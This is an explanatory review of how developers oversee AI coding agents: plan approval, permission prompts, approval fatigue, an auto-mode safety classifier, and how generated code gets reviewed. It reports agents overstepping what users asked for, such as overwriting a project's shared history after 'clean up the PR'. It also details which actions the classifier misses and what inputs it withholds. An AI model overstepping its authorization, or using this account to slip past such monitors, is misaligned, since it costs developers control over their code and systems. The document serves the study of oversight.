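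Anthropic doesn't define "reject" either. Users have to choose "No, keep planning" to ask for any change, so the 39% rejection rate may include people who liked the plan but wanted a small change, such as a different button label. It may also count several drafts of the same plan. If users eventually approved a version of every plan, that rate would mean about two rejections for every three approvals, which looks like ordinary revision.

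The figure is even less informative about the 61% of plans that users accepted. Some developers will have read them closely and others only the first line. Anthropic doesn't report how long people spent on a plan, whether they could explain it afterwards, or whether they read the resulting code. A developer could send the deletion plan back twice over the wording of the email, then approve the third draft without ever thinking about invoices.

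### Planning as a way to stay in control

The best evidence for planning comes from observing experienced developers. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience and surveyed 99 others. Of the 11 observed developers who were designing something new, eight wrote their own plans, two revised the agent's drafts and one had the agent polish a plan they had written.

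They also had the agent carry out only a few steps at a time. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let it do more than six at once. The median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt, and nine carefully reviewed every change. Someone who worked through the deletion plan this way would see the endpoint's code on its own, before the agent started on the emails, and would have a fair chance of noticing the missing ownership check.

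This supports planning more than it supports approving an agent's plan once and letting it run. The developers in the study mostly did the planning themselves and then checked the work in small pieces, so the benefit could come from either habit. Survey respondents who mentioned following a well-defined plan judged agents suitable for it by 28 to 2, but those who mentioned high-level planning judged agents unsuitable by 23 to 13. The developers may also have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching, and the study dates from autumn 2025, when models needed more correction.

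Anthropic's course makes a more general case for approval. Without a written plan, only one engineer knows the approach, and a colleague first sees it as a finished diff, when changes are slow. The course recommends revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement it, which is a much higher standard than pressing "yes". An engineer who had to implement the deletion plan, for example, would probably ask about the invoices. Once the plan meets this standard, the team saves it with the code and later compares the diff with it.

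The course uses less demanding measures of success: the share of changes that merge after the first attempt, the time from plan approval to merging, the number of rounds of rework, and how often the merged diff still matches the plan. None of these measures whether anyone understood the change. A team that approved everything unread could do very well on the first three until something broke. The deletion code would do well on the fourth, because it matches its plan, which never mentions invoices.

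### The case against plan mode

Kellogg, in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, objects that planning makes software more complicated. He gave 10 to 15 job candidates the same practical interview, in which they built a small web app with whatever AI tools they liked. Those who planned longer produced longer, more complex implementations, a correlation he calls "almost perfect". He thinks this happens because extra features seem to take no effort during planning, so the person and the model each prompt the other to add more. In the deletion example, they might add sensible-sounding features such as a grace period, a data export, an audit log and a nightly cleanup job.

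Kellogg gives no measurements and admits his explanation might be wrong. Candidates who planned longer may have been more ambitious, or less sure what to do. Still, his observation gives some reason to doubt that plan review keeps scope under control, since developers can remove work while discussing a plan but can also easily add it. He recommends explaining the business and its quirks to the agent and then giving it more control, so he isn't arguing that developers should understand more of the code.

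*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) is mainly about developers' understanding. Nadeem built a desktop coding app, Nuanced, in the belief that planning would become the most important part of building software with AI. Users talked through a feature, answered questions and approved a long specification before any coding began. The approach failed, and Nadeem's account is more persuasive because Nadeem had built a product on the opposite view.

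Nadeem thinks plan modes have served two purposes, giving the agent precise instructions and helping people understand what they are building. Better models need fewer instructions because they make reasonable assumptions. People need to understand what they are building more than ever, but Nadeem thinks a plan is a poor way to help them do so. Early users had little interest in the specifications, which were long and tiring to read. The company added a guided tour of the important parts, but this only put more text on the screen. The process also forced people to decide what they wanted before they had built anything, even though a first attempt often changes their minds.

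Nuanced's failure doesn't show that all plans fail, because it was only one product and its long specifications were very different from a plan made for quick scanning. But *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) similarly found that most of the specification-tool users it studied read the specifications only partially or had agents review them.

The argument about better models holds for some of the deletion plan's gaps but not others. A good model will probably check that customers can delete only their own accounts, because almost every website needs this. But it can't know that the company's sales team promised customers thirty days to change their minds, unless someone wrote that down where the model could find it.

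### Experiments on reviewing plans

No published experiment appears to have tested whether developers who review a plan catch more errors or understand the code better than developers who don't, though two experiments come close.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some could edit the agent's plan and others had to accept it. Editing didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust, and many people in every group trusted plausible but flawed plans. One flawed plan combined two actions into one step, which led the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, and only 10–13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also made already good plans slightly worse on average. The participants were crowdworkers doing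 unfamiliar tasks, so programmers reading plans for their own software might do better.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers work on a website for managing conference papers. Each completed one task with Claude Code's ordinary planning and another with Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about the design and keeps a list of the answers. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules they believed it followed. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described didn't match the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia.

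One mismatch closely resembles the gap in the deletion endpoint. A participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers' PDFs because the code had no access check on the address that served them.

The study shows that people can approve a plan, receive working software and still be wrong about roughly one in eight of the rules they think it follows. Seven participants began to doubt their designs only in the survey after the Claude Code task, when they had to describe what they had built. One of them, thinking about the paper statuses and user roles that the plan hadn't covered, said "I was not careful enough to approve the plan". Because everyone planned in some form, the study can't show what plan review adds compared with no plan.

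## Permission prompts, automatic approval and default settings

Once a developer approves the account-deletion plan, the agent edits files, runs tests and perhaps changes the database. In manual mode, Claude Code requires the developer's approval for most of these actions. Many developers now work without those prompts, either because they turned them off or because Anthropic made automatic approval the default in August 2026. How much oversight they lose depends on how well they checked the prompts before and what the prompts let them check.

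### How a permission prompt works

A permission prompt interrupts the loop between the model and the harness. When the model requests a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness checks it against the developer's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the call, and an allow rule lets it run. If neither kind of rule applies and the action could change something, the harness shows the developer the request and waits for an answer.

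A developer's answer to a permission prompt can also affect later requests. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" won't see that kind of prompt again. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code also add "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to most prompts for shell commands. Choosing this option approves the command and removes nearly all later prompts.

Most permission prompts give developers little information for deciding whether to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more informative because they usually include a diff.

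A developer can read a permission prompt in full and still not know what they are allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. The same paper examined 290 user reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

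### Why repetition weakens the check

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention as approval requests repeat. Almost every request is harmless, so approving without reading saves time and is almost always safe. Nothing on the screen marks the rare harmful request. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same kind of complacency in people watching reliable automation.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so careless approval is probably more common than the figures suggest.

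One interviewee who did read each request found it exhausting. Another said that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". That developer sometimes went straight to bypass mode.

In the same survey, however, 77% of people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If their answers are accurate, fatigue should matter most for commands that look ordinary, like the one that runs `setup.py`.

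Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. This is a problem for the "don't ask again" option, because a developer who selects it in a moment of impatience can create a permanent rule.

### What Claude Code users do with prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier article. Since most commands are harmless, that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts.

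Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, so this rule permits nearly anything. Some people who wrote it probably just wanted to run their own scripts.

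The share of users with such allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Developers who skip permission prompts or write broad rules see fewer prompts, so the 97% figure comes disproportionately from people who still get prompted by Claude Code. It can't measure how closely anyone supervises a session with no prompts.

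Running commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, is another way to reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut permission prompts by 84%. But someone has to configure the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own setup.

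### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

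Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
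| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5% (right-hand side of the table). They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked. The classifier's misses may have been harder for everyone to recognize. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

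Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs. Reducing the number of prompts would help with only some of these causes.

The testers' lack of personal stake is a serious limitation, because a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read than a tester paid to finish a task. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how many of them write software for a living, since Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart.

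Anthropic does not report how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, or how many different dangerous commands it used. The first figure matters because either could catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. If the study used only a few different dangerous commands, its 1,053 sessions tested human attention thoroughly but the classifier much less so.

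Anthropic sells the tool and published the results to justify changing its default. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior. He pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

### When people do refuse

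An independent experiment found that people refused much more often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

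Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, so they were worth reading. A developer using Claude Code, by contrast, may see dozens of acceptable shell commands in a row. The difference between 13.6% and 59.6% gives some reason to think that prompts can work better when they are few and readable. But the people, tasks and actions all differed, so it's unclear how much the wording contributed.

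Yan's other two groups suggest that showing fewer prompts may not be enough. In one, a model approved 8 routine actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of those 7, no better than the people who saw every prompt. In the other group, participants first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about.

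People often want to be asked for permission, and then grant it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although the group that wrote its own rules blocked the least. Developers might similarly feel in control because Claude Code asks them, even if they rarely refuse.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode replaces most of the developer's answers with the classifier's. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order, with some exceptions:

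1. *The user's rules.* Claude Code first applies the developer's allow, ask and deny rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the Python one, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows `npm test`.
2. *Reading and editing.* It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need a check.
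3. *The classifier.* It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5. These are mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. *After a block.* If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return.

The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.

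In the original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where an agent had done more than it should have, the full system missed about nine (17%).

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a developer might say "clean up the PR", and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the developer hadn't asked for.

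Anthropic has since changed the classifier and reports that further testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, cut its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests. Yan cites this test as evidence that such systems miss some actions that go beyond what the user authorized.

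Evidence from real use points in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference could come from the kind of work they did in each.

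In its earlier article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, it instead asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode is probably safer for most users, even if it is worse for the few who carefully review every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

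### A safe action can still produce wrong code

The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user requested. It isn't meant to check whether the code is correct, and it can't make the developer understand the code.

Suppose the agent writes the account-deletion endpoint so that any customer can delete another customer's account. This is an ordinary edit to a file in the project folder, so Claude Code allows it at the second step and the classifier never reviews it. The agent then runs the tests, which pass. If it tries to run a migration on the live database, the classifier should block it, because production migrations are on its default list. No step is designed to catch the missing ownership check.

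A few of the classifier's rules do concern code. By default, it blocks the agent from disabling a test that guards a security feature, or from committing a change that would send secrets elsewhere when the code runs. It also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so on a team that uses pull requests, a person still has to approve the agent's changes before it can merge them.

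A developer working alone may have no such point. Anthropic's earlier article listed pushing directly to the main branch (the shared version of the code) among the actions to block. The November 2026 defaults allow it for the repository the agent is working in, unless the pushed content breaks another rule. Developers can add a rule that requires a prompt before every push.

The feature's name doesn't help people distinguish the two kinds of checking. Anthropic describes the classifier as reviewing actions "instead of you", which a developer could easily take to mean that something has reviewed the work. InfoQ (2026) quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that the AI is "now the approver, not just the actor", while most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver.

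Auto mode also removes the edit prompts that let developers in manual mode review code a few lines at a time, while it is still easy to redirect the agent. Testers in the 1,053-tester experiment missed a dangerous command, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have missed a wrong line in a diff.

Anthropic justifies skipping these prompts by saying that developers can review edits later through version control. They can, but they may not, and a large diff is harder to review than a small one. Auto mode may also give them more to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode causes even part of the increase, someone has to find time to review the extra pull requests.

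### Fewer clarifying questions

In auto mode, Claude Code also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The agent still asks them when the developer's prompt or a saved set of instructions explicitly relies on them.

In July 2026, a developer named Milco published what appears to be a related instruction in *Proceed Without Asking*. Frustrated that Claude Code kept going in directions he hadn't approved, he found a passage in its built-in instructions that told the model the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions. The passage continued, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." Milco was watching, and had manual mode on by default. So the model can be told to keep going outside auto mode too, although the passage seems to apply only to some users.

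Losing these questions may reduce developers' understanding more than losing permission prompts does. A developer can answer "May I run the tests?" with a simple yes, but has to think about the design to answer "Should deleting a customer also delete their invoices?" If the agent doesn't ask, it makes that decision itself, and the decision is much harder to reverse after customers have lost their invoices than on the day the code is written.

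Such questions used to be fairly common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic hasn't reported how these figures changed after auto mode became the default.

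### Careful code reviewers and action approval

The survey by Wu and colleagues offers little evidence that developers who skip permission prompts make up for it elsewhere. Developers who carefully reviewed agent-written code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%).

Developers were least likely to approve requests without checking them when the requests were to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often did so), and most likely when they were for access to the internet or connected tools (36%). That ordering is sensible, but 21% is still high for passwords.

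Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to compensate. They also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and this relationship was significant in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action type that Wu and colleagues tested. Developers who delegate more may therefore pay less attention to permission prompts.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. Knowing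 about incidents seems unlikely to make anyone careless, so some unmeasured difference between these groups may be responsible.

Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more draining were somewhat more likely to say that they approve code they don't fully understand. The correlation is small (0.22), and the survey can't show which comes first. If prompts use up attention that developers would otherwise spend on the code, removing them could improve code review.

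Approving an action without reading it isn't always a mistake, since someone who has seen the same test command a hundred times learns nothing from reading it again. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so they couldn't distinguish developers who had set safe commands to run automatically from those who hadn't, even though the first group's remaining prompts would be riskier.

### Whether defaults cause the behavior

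Anthropic's autonomy study appeared in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People had to change a setting to do this, so the default can't have caused it. Tedious prompts or growing trust in the agent might have contributed.

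But judging by the same figures, defaults also seem to matter. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions didn't use full automatic approval. Some surely preferred to approve actions themselves, while others probably never changed the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that its default pushed new users toward approving each action, so part of the later shift may just be people adjusting the tool to suit them.

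The study also compares users with different levels of experience rather than tracking individuals over time. It covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have wanted more automation from the start.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which requires some attention to the work.

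Still, experienced users left about ten of every eleven turns uninterrupted. The Decoder, a news site, concluded from the same data that these users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic notes that harder tasks might also need more interruptions. And someone can interrupt without having read any code because the agent is slow, which was the reason for 17% of interruptions.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, starting August 14, 2026, unless the user had already chosen something else. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first, but later releases extended the default to every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Some exceptions remain, such as organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic's argument for the change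 is that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel (Vorwerck, *Running auto mode in production*, 2026).

Researchers could use this staggered change to help answer the causal question. They could compare how often people opened diffs, how long they spent on them and how many defects they missed before and after August 14, with Enterprise users as a comparison group for the first weeks. Anthropic has published figures on blocked commands and pull requests, but none on whether people read more or less of the code.

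The effect probably depends on how each developer worked before. The quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode had almost no checks, so auto mode gives those developers more protection if they switch. Developers who clicked through every prompt lose little. Those who read each edit in manual mode but never chose a setting could lose that review, because their sessions now start in a mode that doesn't show them edits for approval.

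## How developers check finished code and what they miss

When an agent edits files without asking, the developer may not see any of the code until the work is finished. In the account-deletion example, the missing ownership check is then a small omission in a large diff. Whether the developer finds it depends on how much of the diff they read and whether they know what to look for.

### How long it takes to read generated code

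The best-known figures on review speed long predate coding agents. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, where 50 developers spent ten months reviewing every change to a conferencing product. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster or reviewed more code at once. The article recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, reviewing at most 400 lines at a time and stopping after about an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

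Suppose an agent produces 5,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, the reading time is:

5,000 lines ÷ 400 lines per hour = 12.5 hours

That is about a week of reviewing at two or three one-hour sittings a day. The practitioner mentioned earlier, whose output reached 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week, would need 25 to 50 hours a week to review it.

Developers who read more slowly also miss many defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed several hundred programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. It found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Reading at 200 lines an hour would double the reading time to 25 hours, and even at the recommended pace, reviews caught only somewhat more than half of the defects.

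The Cisco figures are rough. They come from Smart Bear, which made the review software that Cisco used. According to a summary on mikeconley.ca, the researchers didn't fully trust the software's defect records, so they counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. People may also read simple code faster and find fewer defects in it because it has fewer. Some generated lines, such as repetitive test data, need little attention. The 12.5 hours is a reasonable estimate for a change in which most lines matter.

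Reading code once through is much quicker than inspecting it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute and a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, an agent writes 5,000 lines in about half an hour and a person reads them in two to four hours. But even 20 lines a minute is 1,200 an hour, which is faster than the speed at which the Cisco reviewers seemed to stop looking.

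### Large changes that arrive while the developer is elsewhere

Developers could spread this reading out by following the agent as it works, but the 17 mostly experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely did. When they looked at an agent's log, they usually just glanced at it. One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. In the more recent survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, though the survey can't show how closely they watch.

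When agents run for longer, some developers use the wait to start more agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several agents at once. The interviewees most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and typically started the extra ones while waiting for the first to finish. They estimated that 45% of their coding now happened in parallel sessions. They were chosen because they work this way, so the figure is weak evidence about other developers.

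Several developers had trouble keeping track of their agent sessions. They returned to a session and found that the agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't noticed. One couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window. Another caught up by reading the notes the sessions produced and said, "I'm not looking at code."

A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* works on three to eight projects at once and saves bigger tasks "for moments where I'm distracted". While writing the quoted post, the developer had agents refactoring four projects (reorganizing the code without changing what it does), each for an hour or two. This is a sensible use of time, but the largest changes get the least attention while they are under way. All four might finish at about the same time, leaving the developer with four large diffs and little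 idea of how the agents arrived at them.

Running even a few agents in parallel creates a review backlog. If three agents each change 400 lines in half an hour, a developer needs three hours to read the changes carefully.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now submits about three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

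Some of the excess code probably goes unread. *Agentic Code Review* cites a figure from Faros, a company that sells tools in this market, showing that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. That could mean many pull requests or few, depending on how common unreviewed merges were before. The article argues that this happened because reviewers fell behind, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

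On a team, the person who submits the code and the person who reviews it may each rely on the other to check it. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Reviewers' burden had grown because of the number and size of pull requests and "a lack of author stewardship". A reviewer could once assume that the author knew the code from writing it. If the author has only skimmed an agent's diff, the reviewer may be the first person to read it properly, and may not realize this.

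### What teams mean by manual review

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't keep up. Among respondents, 67% said pull requests had grown, half said developers were opening at least 25% more of them, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

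Still, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code and that they themselves don't understand every detail of it. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

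"Manual review" can mean anything from reading every line to scrolling through the diff. According to 68% of respondents, reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny, which makes skimming more of a problem. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

The survey by Wu and colleagues, which had no such sponsor, had similar results. 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-generated code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, which would remain difficult even with unlimited time.

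Few teams can tell whether their reviews have become worse. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organization tracks defects that reach production, while 30% said it tracks how many tokens its AI tools use.

### The shortcuts developers use

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe in more detail how people review code they don't have time to read. They interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the study can't show how common each habit is. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, and some habits may have changed since then as agents improved.

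One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Most took shortcuts at least sometimes. One reason is that the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing a problem, so asking for a correction can mean starting the review again.

One developer looks at all the *method signatures* before sharing any code. A signature gives the name of a piece of code, the information it takes in and what it returns. Reading signatures is a quick way to find code that shouldn't be there. In the deletion example, it could reveal that the agent had written a new function for changing accounts when the site already had one. An alert reader who saw `deleteAccount(accountId)` might also ask where the account number comes from. But the signature looks the same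 whether or not the code inside checks who owns the account.

**Relying on passing tests.** Another developer has the agent run the tests and show the results, because these are easier to review than the code. A third thought that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". Tests are good at catching broken behavior that someone thought to test, including old features that a change has damaged, but they can't catch violations of requirements that nobody tested. For example, the deletion plan's login test passes with or without the ownership check.

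The agent often writes the tests too, so a misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test meant to check it. Many changes also come without tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 42.9% of pull requests involving agents include tests, compared with 40.0% of those without detectable agent involvement. Some changes don't need tests, but when a pull request adds a feature without one, "all tests pass" may only mean that the old features still work.

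**Reading the agent's summary.** The developer who skims signatures also reads the agent's closing summary and checks that it fits the work. A summary can reveal that the agent misread the request or made an unexpected change, such as an edit to the login page. It is much less useful for finding mistakes the agent didn't notice, since the summary is unlikely to include them. Summaries can also leave out things the agent considered. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs from a scientific software project "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways".

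The Cisco researchers had a similar worry about notes that developers attached to their own code. Reviewers found hardly any defects in changes with such notes, perhaps because they only checked that the code matched the notes, which AgileConnection calls a "matching game". After reading 300 of these reviews, the researchers thought it more likely that developers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, and that reviewers still argued with them. This benefit may not extend to agents, because an agent can produce a summary without critically rereading its code.

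For big pull requests, one developer asks the agent to trace the function calls and draw how data moves through the change. The diagram helps them see whether the main components are present and connected correctly. For the deletion feature, it could show that nothing triggers the confirmation email. But the path from the settings page to the endpoint to the database would probably look the same with or without the ownership check. The developer also has to trust that the agent drew what the code does and not what it was meant to do.

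Several developers checked the plan instead of the code, treating a good plan as evidence of good code. But code can follow a plan exactly and still be unsafe, as the deletion plan shows.

**Trusting the agent with unfamiliar code.** One developer said they usually have to trust the model about software libraries they have never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Even reading every line, they probably couldn't have recognized a subtle mistake in Go. A third gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident when they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the code is right, but both agents can make the same mistake if the prompt is ambiguous.

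Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, given how long a full inspection takes. But interviews can't measure how many defects the shortcuts let through, because the developers don't know what they missed.

### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues measured this directly in the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people, aged 19 to 35, complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each task required one function, such as one that calculates what a gym member owes. Participants had a written list of requirements, an editor showing the code, a place to run it with their own inputs, and a set of automatic checks that the code had to pass before they could move on. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

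Without telling participants which was which, the researchers varied the code that the agent first produced:

| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a requirement | Pass |
| Visible failure | Breaks a requirement | Fail, with a comment that points out the problem |

Each participant did six tasks, two in each condition, in two rounds of three. The researchers varied the order between participants and showed them their first-round results before the second round.

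Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. *Perceived oversight* is how confident participants said they were in the solution and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it. *Behavioral oversight* is what they were observed doing, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect. The experiment tested whether the first two are signs of the third, as people often assume.

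Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had succeeded, so their confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had fixed a defect.

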